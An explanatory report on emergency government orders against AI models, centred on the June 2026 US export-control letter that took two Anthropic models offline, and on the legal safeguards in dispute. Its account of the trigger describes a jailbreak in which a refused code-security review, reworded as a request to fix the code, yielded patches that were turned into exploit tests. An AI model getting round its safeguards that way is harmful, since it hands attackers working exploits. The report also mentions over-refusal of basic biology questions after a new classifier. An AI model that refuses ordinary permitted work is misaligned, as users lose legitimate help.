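# Emergency government orders on AI models: published reasons, time limits and court review

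## What an emergency order on an AI model is, and the three safeguards in dispute

An emergency order on an AI model is a binding instruction from an executive body, such as a ministry or a security agency, to suspend, modify or restrict the model at once. The company must comply before any hearing, whereas in ordinary regulation an agency announces its plan and hears the people affected before it decides. Governments have only recently begun to issue such orders on national-security grounds. In the best-known case, in June 2026, a confidential letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two of its models worldwide.

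The dispute over these orders concerns three safeguards: a published legal basis, an expiry date (a "sunset clause") and prompt review by a court. Each comes in several versions, ranging from ones that would barely burden a government to ones that would change what it can do in an emergency.

### What an order can require

In this report, an AI model means a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that uses them to turn a user's prompt into a reply. A government or company can interfere with a model in many ways without switching it off. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts these into a list for AI companies correcting their own products after release, modelled on how cybersecurity teams respond to incidents. A government order makes the same measures compulsory.

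The bluntest measure is to cut off all access to the model. The provider can withdraw it from the market, disconnect power to the machines that run it or, at the extreme, destroy its weights. Nobody can undo that last step if the order turns out to be a mistake.

An order can instead bar some users, either by blocking named accounts or by blocking everyone who isn't on an approved list. This only works if the provider knows who its users are, and often it doesn't, particularly when people use the model through another company's application. In June 2026, Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so an order barring access by foreign nationals resulted in a shutdown for everyone.

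Disabling one capability is narrower still. The provider might filter out replies that look like malicious code or the genome of a virus, stop the model from browsing the web, or retrain it to refuse certain requests. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the usual retraining method steers a model away from dangerous replies without removing the underlying ability. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, can still bring that ability out.

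Slowing the service means capping how many prompts a user can send, or how many replies the model can produce, per hour. This matters most when the harm depends on volume. *Deployment Corrections* describes a hypothetical scenario in which users run many automated agents on a model for political sabotage and theft of trade secrets. The company responds by restoring an old hourly limit, with exemptions for customers such as emergency services. Finally, the provider can return to an earlier version of the model if it has reason to think that version lacks the fault.

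Most of the items on this list have since been proposed in Congress. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, describes a "graduated deployment-corrections framework". Its steps range from throttling to disabling a capability to suspension and shutdown. They also include moving dependent operations to a backup system or an earlier version.

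The choice of measure matters to people who have done nothing wrong. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown is more likely than a targeted restriction to break the products that other firms have built on a model, and that in some industries this could lead to deaths. They contrast this with Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's withdrawal of its science model Galactica after three days, before anyone had come to depend on either. A model that hospitals or power companies have used for a year would probably be harder to withdraw safely.

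### Hosted and open-weight models

All of these measures assume that somebody controls the model. The provider controls a hosted model because the weights sit on its own computers or a cloud company's, and users send prompts and receive replies over the internet. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights in Anthropic's service never leave the provider's servers. The provider can therefore intervene in every use. It can refuse all requests or only those from certain accounts, check each reply before sending it, count requests and hold some back, or load an older set of weights onto the same machines. Users have no say in this and may not notice the milder measures.

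Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, so the developer cannot cut off or slow their access. They can usually remove any filter that came with the model, and publishing a safer earlier version does not delete the later one from their computers. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework for this reason, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models. A government could still order the developer to stop offering the file, or order a cloud company to stop running the model for customers. Such orders would slow the spread of new copies, but existing copies would still work.

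A leak of one model can also lead to the withdrawal of another. *Deployment Corrections* describes another scenario in which thieves leak the weights of one company's model, and users of the leaked copy work out attacks that defeat the safeguards on a second company's hosted model. The second company withdraws its model because nobody can withdraw the leaked one. A government might issue an emergency order against a hosted model for the same reason.

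### What each safeguard could mean

A full published legal basis would state the law the official relied on, the test in that law, and the official's finding that the model met it. A government could instead publish only the statute and section, from which an adversary would probably learn little. Publishing the finding would reveal more, such as that officials concluded a jailbreak lets users get serious help with cyberattacks. A government could also go beyond the full legal basis and publish its evidence, but that would mean releasing test results and perhaps the jailbreak itself, which could spread the danger the order was meant to contain.

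An official might give the reasons for an order to the company alone, to a committee of Congress, or to a judge as closed evidence, which is classified material that the court sees and the company does not. Each of these shares the reasons with someone outside the agency, but none of them is publication. In June 2026 the government at first disclosed very little. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, observed that the government had not released the order, the reason for it, or its legal basis.

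A time limit can apply to the power to make orders or to each order. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, has a limit on the power itself. The act has always had a sunset clause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), so Congress must keep renewing it. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals, and two lapses in the last 40 years, the more recent in October and November 2025. The latest extension moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). It was part of a stopgap funding measure signed in early September, as GovCon Wire reported in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

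The clearest model for a time limit on the order itself is a proposal about communications networks. A summary from the Office of Rep. Eshoo, *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, describes a plan under which a presidential shutdown order would last 48 hours unless congressional leaders agreed to extend it. Congress's audit office would then issue a report.

When a power expires, Congress has to decide again whether officials should have it, but that does little for a company whose model was taken offline in the second year of a five-year term. The official has to review that company's case again when the order itself expires, and how thorough the review is depends on what renewal requires. Under US sanctions law, for example, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, which the president can do alone.

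Judicial review varies in timing, depth and effect on the order. A court can review an order before it takes effect, as a judge does with a search warrant, or the company can obey and then sue. The court may or may not be able to grant a stay, which suspends the order until the court rules. Without a stay, a company can win months later and still have lost most of what it sued to protect. "Prompt" review is also ambiguous, because it can mean a short deadline for the company to sue with no deadline for the court to rule.

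How deeply a court reviews an order is harder to see from outside. Suppose an agency cuts off all access to a hosted model because a tester has got past the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. A court that reviews only the agency's power would decide whether the statute covers such an order. Under export law, that might depend on whether a company "exports" anything when it answers a prompt from a foreigner, which is the question in the title of *Is Access to Fable an Export?* in the Harvard Law Review. The judges could decide that without knowing anything about the jailbreak.

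Review for reasonableness is stricter. The court checks whether the agency had evidence for its finding, considered what it should have considered, and explained its decision coherently. This is roughly the general test in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the main US statute on how agencies must act and how courts review them. The judges do not ask whether they would have made the same decision.

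Proportionality, a test more familiar in European and Canadian courts, is the most searching form of review. The measure must suit its aim, go no further than needed and do less harm than good. Here the agency would have to explain why a filter on cyberattack requests, or a block on certain accounts, would not have been enough. US courts do not generally apply this test to agency decisions, though they ask similar questions when deciding some constitutional claims. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of how companies might challenge AI restrictions in US courts, treats free speech and due process as grounds for a challenge separate from those in administrative law.

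The safeguards also depend on one another. Judges can decide whether the agency had the power to issue an order by reading the order and the statute. To decide whether the order was reasonable, they also need the finding and at least some of the evidence, even if they see it only in a closed hearing. An order that expires after 48 hours will usually end before any court has heard the case, so a very short time limit can partly substitute for review, provided that the agency cannot simply reissue the order.

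### The US powers that could reach a model

US law already contains at least five powers that might apply to an AI model, though Congress wrote none of them for that purpose. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) governs exports of goods and technology with both civil and military uses. It allows the Commerce Department to send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a specified export. Just Security reports that the department has used these letters fairly regularly for shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the main sanctions law, lets the president block foreign-linked transactions after declaring an emergency. It exempts "informational materials", and the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* finds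 it unclear whether that exemption covers a model's weights. The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Its best-known power, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains, is to make companies put government contracts first. A later commentary from the Institute for Law & AI describes the act's powers of compulsion as "designed for steel mills and tank factories". Procurement exclusion under 10 U.S.C. 3252 protects government systems from sabotage by an adversary through the supply chain, according to the statutory text quoted in *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation*. An excluded company can lose government business, but exclusion does not by itself take a model offline. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606) gives the president control of radio and wire communications in war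 and some other emergencies. JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) calls it rarely if ever invoked. Jessica Rosenworcel, a former head of the US communications regulator, said in Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet* that no one had directly applied it to the internet, but the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law raises the possibility that it could be used to slow data centres.

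Of the five, ECRA comes closest, since it also allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The Biden administration issued a rule that put model weights on the export-control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. On 2 June 2026, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It asks companies to let the government examine new models before wider release, but the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that this review is voluntary and that the order does not impose licensing.

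Rozenshtein concludes that Congress will have to supply standards and a process if the federal government means to treat models as assets it can switch on and off. Not all AI companies oppose such a power. Shortly before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessment finds unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

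### The question and the three positions

The dispute is over whether an emergency order on an AI model should have to carry three safeguards: a published legal basis, an expiry date and a right to prompt court review. Defenders of broad executive discretion say it should not, because officials facing a fast and secret danger must be free to act at once and in confidence. Others would let the order take effect immediately but require the government to publish its reasons and defend the order in court within days, and the order would lapse unless renewed. A third group opposes any special emergency power, even with these conditions, and thinks a government that wants to stop a model should have to rely on ordinary law and ordinary courts.

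## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer of these safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to keep both models from foreign nationals, and by that night no customer anywhere could use either model.

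### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model before releasing it, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). A person close to the company said the government had also approved the launch, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Trust between officials and Anthropic was already low. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

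Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, produced the jailbreak that set off the order. The security executive Katie Moussouris, apparently the only outside expert to have read their paper, described the method in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with flaws they had planted, and asked Fable to review it all for security issues. When Fable refused, they asked it to "fix this code", which it did. Through several manual steps, they then turned the repairs into scripts that test the patches. The worry is that a repair can reveal the original weakness to anyone who compares the old code with the new.

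Amazon told Anthropic about the finding, but accounts differ on how it reached the White House. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with officials about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, whom he spoke to that day. The Financial Times, which Mowshowitz also quotes, reported that Jassy spoke to officials on 12 June and raised broad concerns about advanced models rather than a problem specific to Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. He told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk, S&P Global (2026) reported.

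On Friday 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Several accounts mention a deadline of about 90 minutes but differ on its purpose. Herrera and Nolan describe it as part of an ultimatum before the formal order, while Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* describes it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time. Anthropic had both models offline by 10 pm.

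Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. He did not formally order a shutdown, but Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it could be sure of obeying only by cutting off everyone. Lutnick seems to have intended this. According to a Wall Street Journal passage that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei told him that evening, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

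The order also cut off allies. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption, and the administration refused.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who now co-chairs a presidential council on science and technology, gave the fullest statement of the government's side in a post on X the day after the order. He presented it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so some of it is second-hand. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had got past the guardrails separating the public model from Mythos's full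 hacking abilities. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Amodei declined, and the officials then acted "reluctantly". Sacks accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

Other officials gave Politico a similar account, published in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). They said they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". The reason Lutnick stated in the letter was the risk that military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia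 would obtain the models.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that same evening, said that Lutnick's letter gave no specifics about the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. As Anthropic understood it, the technique involved asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said these flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over a narrow one would in effect stop all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

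Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws in tests. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. The news site Semafor reported that the order was also motivated by a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic disputed that motive, and a spokesperson said the White House had not raised the issue in its conversations about the jailbreak.

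Anthropic accepts that the technique got Fable to do something its safeguards were set to block. Anthropic and the government disagree about how much that matters. The government considered the breach itself dangerous, because someone who gets past the safeguards once might reach Mythos's full abilities the next time. Anthropic judged the breach by the output it produced, which users could get elsewhere. Mowshowitz, who sides with Anthropic on this point, proposes settling the dispute by testing whether someone using the same technique through Fable could exploit an unpatched flaw in real software that Mythos could exploit and older models could not. Neither side's public account includes such a test.

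The public technical evidence favours Anthropic, but most of it comes from the company and people who took its side, because the government did not publish its own. Moussouris thought the finding should never have led to an export control, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

The motive for the order is harder to judge. Sacks denied that it was connected to Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration, including the Pentagon's decision to blacklist the company as a supply-chain risk. Yet Rozenshtein notes that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities.

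### The legal theory, step by step

Outsiders could examine the government's legal reasoning only after the letter leaked. Reuters saw a copy on 15 June, and Bloomberg published the text the next day. Lutnick relied on one regulation and one section of ECRA.

The regulation is 15 C.F.R. 744.22, part of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers under ECRA. Companies can normally check a public list to see whether their product needs an export licence. An "is informed" letter imposes a licence requirement without using that list. Section 744.22(b) allows such a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that exports will end up in "military-intelligence" use in certain countries. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Kessler told the House committee that these letters do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as ordinary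 export licences do, and that no such review took place in Anthropic's case.

The regulation names a limited set of countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. Lutnick applied his requirement to every country and every foreign person, so even a Canadian in San Francisco needed a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide requirement. The Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

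That mismatch may be why he also cited section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50, ECRA's provision for interim controls on emerging technology. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. In their letter *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Liccardo, Obernolte, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had first gone through the interagency review and public notice that they say section 4817 requires. If he had not, they asked on what basis he had skipped them.

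Both authorities apply only to things that export law covers, so they apply to an AI model only if export law covers it. The regulations define "technology" roughly as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. A model's weights might meet that definition, and the Biden administration's short-lived rule covered weights. Mayer Brown believes the June 2026 order was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as the controlled technology, and it notes that Lutnick did not identify any item that the models were needed for.

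Rozenshtein suggests another way to justify the order. If Fable writes instructions for building a cyberattack tool, those instructions might themselves be controlled technology, and they clearly do reach the user. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that this argument can justify the order, because Lutnick restricted the models as a whole rather than any category of reply. The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have been able to use an exception for software already in wide circulation.

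Under the "deemed export" rule, if someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national, the release counts as an export to that person's home country. An American engineer who shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague in Texas has legally exported it to India. An export order could therefore reach people inside the country. The rule does not cover releases to US citizens or permanent residents.

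The theory is weakest here because the rule applies only to a "release", and a person who uses Fable never sees its weights or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. Three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of cloud software as outside export control. They were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks that power today.

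Commerce could respond that access to a model amounts to release because it lets a rival copy much of what the model can do. In a process called distillation, the rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters with an analogy to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should count for models but not for object code.

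Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, wrote in a post quoted by Gizmodo that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all". If he is right, Anthropic could lawfully have kept answering prompts from foreigners. Mowshowitz reads the law similarly but thinks acting on that reading would have been reckless. The company would have risked criminal penalties and an open fight with an administration it needed to persuade, so the order was effective whether or not it was lawful.

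### How the order ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend after the order, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, reporting "significant progress". He dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable, which had stayed offline, returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

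The main technical change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's replies. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Some users complained that Fable now also refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

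A filter on one capability is much narrower than a worldwide shutdown, and a court applying a proportionality test would have asked why the government did not start with a filter. Officials would answer that they did, since according to Sacks they first asked for a fix and Amodei refused. Anthropic would say that 90 minutes and a verbal description were not enough to design a fix, and the new classifier took less than three weeks.

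Anthropic also made promises about its conduct. Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three, according to the law firm Spencer Fane in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026): to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. In its own announcement Anthropic committed itself to four things:

- giving the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, for testing before release;
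- telling officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- providing staff and computing power for joint research;
- working towards a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Spencer Fane, which represented a customer that sued over the order, says the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed. If so, outsiders cannot tell what would break them. Relations between the government and Anthropic have since improved. The commerce secretary said of Anthropic, "They've done what we asked," in an interview reported on 2 September in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

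### Measuring the order against the three safeguards

The government did not publish the order's legal basis. Lutnick told Anthropic privately which provisions he was using and restated the regulation's test, and everyone else learned this from a leak. The leak did not reveal the facts behind his finding. The four House members asked for those facts on 18 June, along with whether other public models had the same capability and what it would take to lift the order. On 3 August, a month after the order ended, five senators were still asking which legal powers the administration meant to use and how a company could answer the evidence against it or appeal. Their *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Gillibrand, Schiff, Warner and colleagues, 2026) warned that customers and allies would turn to Chinese models if they could not predict when American ones might become unavailable. Publishing Lutnick's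 letter on 12 June would probably have told an adversary very little, because he did not describe the jailbreak or mention cybersecurity in it.

The order also had no expiry date. The licence requirement applied "until further notice", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order lasted only 18 days, but the official who imposed it also decided when to end it and kept the power to bring it back. On 26 June he reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", and on 30 June to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane found no defined criteria for doing so and no promise of notice, a hearing or an appeal. An order with no end date can therefore still influence companies after the government lifts it. Kessler told Congress in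 July that AI companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the administration's voluntary process for reviewing new models.

Court review is the most complicated of the three, because Congress restricted it in advance. Section 4821 of Title 50 exempts officials' actions under ECRA from most of the APA, including the chapter on judicial review. Commerce therefore did not have to consult the public before acting. Anyone harmed by the order also lost the usual route into court and the usual argument that an agency acted without adequate evidence or explanation. A judge might have considered whether export law covers chatbot access, but probably not the questions on which Anthropic's case was strongest, which were whether the jailbreak was serious and why the government had singled out Fable when GPT-5.5 could do the same.

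The two remaining kinds of challenge are that the official acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave ("ultra vires") and that the order violated the Constitution. Neither claim depends on the APA, according to a Lawfare analysis of a different statute that also limits review. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that courts can still hear constitutional claims unless Congress clearly rules that out.

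Neither claim is easy to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared an ultra vires claim to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. A challenger must show more than that an agency misread its statute. Lutnick's order departed widely from the settled meaning of "release", but a judge could still have called its interpretation a debatable reading of a vague term.

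A company could argue under the Fifth Amendment that the government took away its business without notice or a hearing. It could also invoke the First Amendment. In 1990s lawsuits over export controls on encryption, EFF, a digital-rights group, helped establish that computer code can be protected speech. But those cases were about publishing software, and Anthropic does not publish Fable's code or weights. A court would have to decide whether the model's replies deserve the same protection.

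Anthropic never brought any of these claims against the June order. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic would probably win if a judge reached the merits, but that suing would mostly end the chance of a political settlement. A company that hopes to release more models under the same officials has a reason to negotiate.

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its product on Fable. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June, the company asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction to block enforcement during the case. It called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that it could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension.

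Legion's central argument was that the order went beyond what ECRA and IEEPA allow. It said that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud, and that using such a model is not a release of technology. It also argued that Fable and its replies were "informational materials", which IEEPA exempts. Because the order was addressed to Anthropic, Legion had to show that the government, rather than Anthropic, had caused its loss. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion's lawyers wrote that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access" and had only obeyed a command backed by threats.

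Legion sued eleven days after the order was issued, and Lutnick lifted the order seven days later. Few courts would have reached a final judgment in that time, and the government had not yet responded when news of the filing came out. Legion dropped the suit once it had access again. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said the case "was never just about Legion", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). But federal courts decide only live disputes, so a request to block an order usually becomes moot when the order ends, because there is nothing left for the judge to stop.

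Ending a disputed action does not automatically make a lawsuit over it moot. Courts sometimes hear a dispute that was too short to litigate and is likely to recur, or one in which the defendant has stopped but remains free to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his lawsuit over the government's No Fly List even though officials had taken him off it, because they had not shown that they would not put him back. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls, which would have given Legion a similar argument, but Legion would have had to pay for a long lawsuit over a model it could already use. As a result, no court has ruled on whether a company exports a model by letting it answer a foreigner's prompt.

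## The case for broad and confidential executive discretion

Officials, judges and legislators all make mistakes, but defenders of broad executive discretion argue that in an emergency officials know more, can act sooner and are better able to keep secrets. In their view, a law that requires officials to publish reasons, set an end date or answer to a judge within days would take away those advantages when they matter most.

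### Four reasons to leave the decision with officials

Officials may know things about a threat that nobody outside government knows. How dangerous a jailbreak is depends partly on who is trying to use it, and the best evidence about that comes from intercepted messages, informants and allied spy agencies. A judge who saw the jailbreak's output could tell whether it looked alarming, but not whether a hostile intelligence service was about to use it. The government could show the judge its files as closed evidence, but defenders of broad discretion doubt that this would help much, since a judge who sees one such case in a decade has little basis for disagreeing with officials who read this material every day.

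Publishing the reason for an order may also show attackers how to exploit the model. The technique behind the June 2026 order was largely a change of wording, so an explanation detailed enough to convince a sceptical expert would have been close to instructions for using it. Attackers could still learn from a vaguer notice which model to probe, and other companies' models may have the same weakness and still be online.

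Defenders of broad discretion also argue that delay is dangerous. If attackers can use a model to break into networks within hours, a week of legal argument gives them time to steal data or damage a power station, and nobody can undo that harm. A company whose model is taken offline by mistake loses money and customers, but it can switch the model back on. Defenders conclude that officials who are unsure should suspend the model before the legal arguments are settled.

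Legislators write rules with past threats in mind. If Congress had defined a dangerous jailbreak as one that gets a model to search for security flaws on request, the Amazon researchers' request to "fix this code" might have fallen outside the definition. Expiry dates have a similar defect, because someone has to set them before anyone knows how long the danger will last. Sacks described a different end point for the June order. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

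### Posner and Vermeule's theory

The fullest academic defence of this view is *Terror in the Balance*, by the American law professors Posner and Vermeule (2007), though it is about terrorism rather than AI. They argue that once a government has taken every measure that improves security without reducing liberty, any further security requires giving up some liberty. In an emergency, they want the executive to choose the balance between the two. They think judges should uphold that choice if the government had any rational basis for it, which in practice means almost always.

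This argument doesn't assume that officials are especially wise. In the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy's summary, even when the executive goes wrong, there is on average little reason to expect judges or legislators to improve matters. Unless judges can tell bad orders from good ones, review will stop or delay some of each. *Foolish Deference*, a critical review from the Brennan Center, lists three objections that the book tries to answer: that officials panic, that an elected majority will put the burdens on minorities, and that every emergency leaves the executive permanently stronger. The reviewer finds the answers cogent but expects many readers to finish the book uneasy.

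Their second book, *The Executive Unbound* (2010), is more about how government works than how it should work. Posner and Vermeule attack "liberal legalism", which a review in The American Conservative defines as the idea that law, made by legislatures and guarded by judges, "does and should constrain the executive". They think law mostly doesn't. According to a review in Law & Liberty, they argue that the War Powers Act of 1973, which Congress passed to limit the president's use of troops, no longer constrains anyone. They say the APA has done better, but only because it is flexible enough to let the government do what it thinks necessary.

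The second book's argument, applied to AI models, suggests that the three safeguards would achieve very little. Officials would publish a paragraph of boilerplate, renew each order on the day it expired and win in court because judges would defer to them. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that the safeguards are dangerous, because a requirement that officials can satisfy with boilerplate will not seriously hinder them in an emergency.

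Posner wants judges to review some of what the executive does. In *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed*, he recalled arguing, with two colleagues, that a court might block President Trump's border wall if Trump could not show that its benefits exceeded its costs. That test is much harder to meet than a rational basis test, though he proposed it for ordinary regulation rather than emergencies.

### What the Supreme Court cases decided

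Government lawyers defending a national-security decision usually cite a few Supreme Court cases, including *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). The Navy had refused a security clearance to a labourer at a submarine base, and he lost his job. The Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of the refusal. The majority reasoned that deciding whom to trust with secrets means predicting how a person will behave, and that this task belongs to the president.

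*Egan* applies poorly to an AI company's product. The secrets in that case belonged to the government, and nobody has a right to see them, whereas a company ordinarily needs no permission to sell software. The majority also described judicial restraint as the default unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. So officials can cite *Egan* against court review when a statute doesn't mention it, but the case is a weak argument against a new statute that requires review.

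*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is closer, because it involved speech by Americans. A human-rights group wanted to teach two organisations on the US terrorist list how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Court upheld a statute that made this a crime. Without demanding hard proof, it accepted the judgement of Congress and the State Department that even peaceful help frees a terrorist group's resources for violence and lends it legitimacy. If a company argued that its model's replies were protected speech, the government would cite this case to defend its prediction of how foreign spies might use them. But the Court was reviewing an act of Congress supported by findings, rather than one official's letter. The justices also wrote that national-security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

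*Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) helps the government most when its motives are in doubt. President Trump had restricted entry from several countries, most with Muslim majorities, and the challengers pointed to his hostile remarks about Muslims. The Court upheld the policy after asking only whether it was plausibly related to the stated security aim. Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* points out that the test came from immigration law, where foreigners abroad are seeking entry. A year later, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the Court rejected the commerce secretary's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, finding that the explanation "seems to have been contrived".

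The essay proposes that courts defer to operational judgements, such as which software the military uses, but check for pretext when officials use a security power to punish someone. An order like the one in June fits neither category well, because Lutnick was not choosing the government's own tools and he presented the order as protection rather than punishment. A court using the essay's other two questions would ask whether the restriction matched the risk that the law addresses, and whether the record supported the official's reasons. The court would need to see the record to answer the second question.

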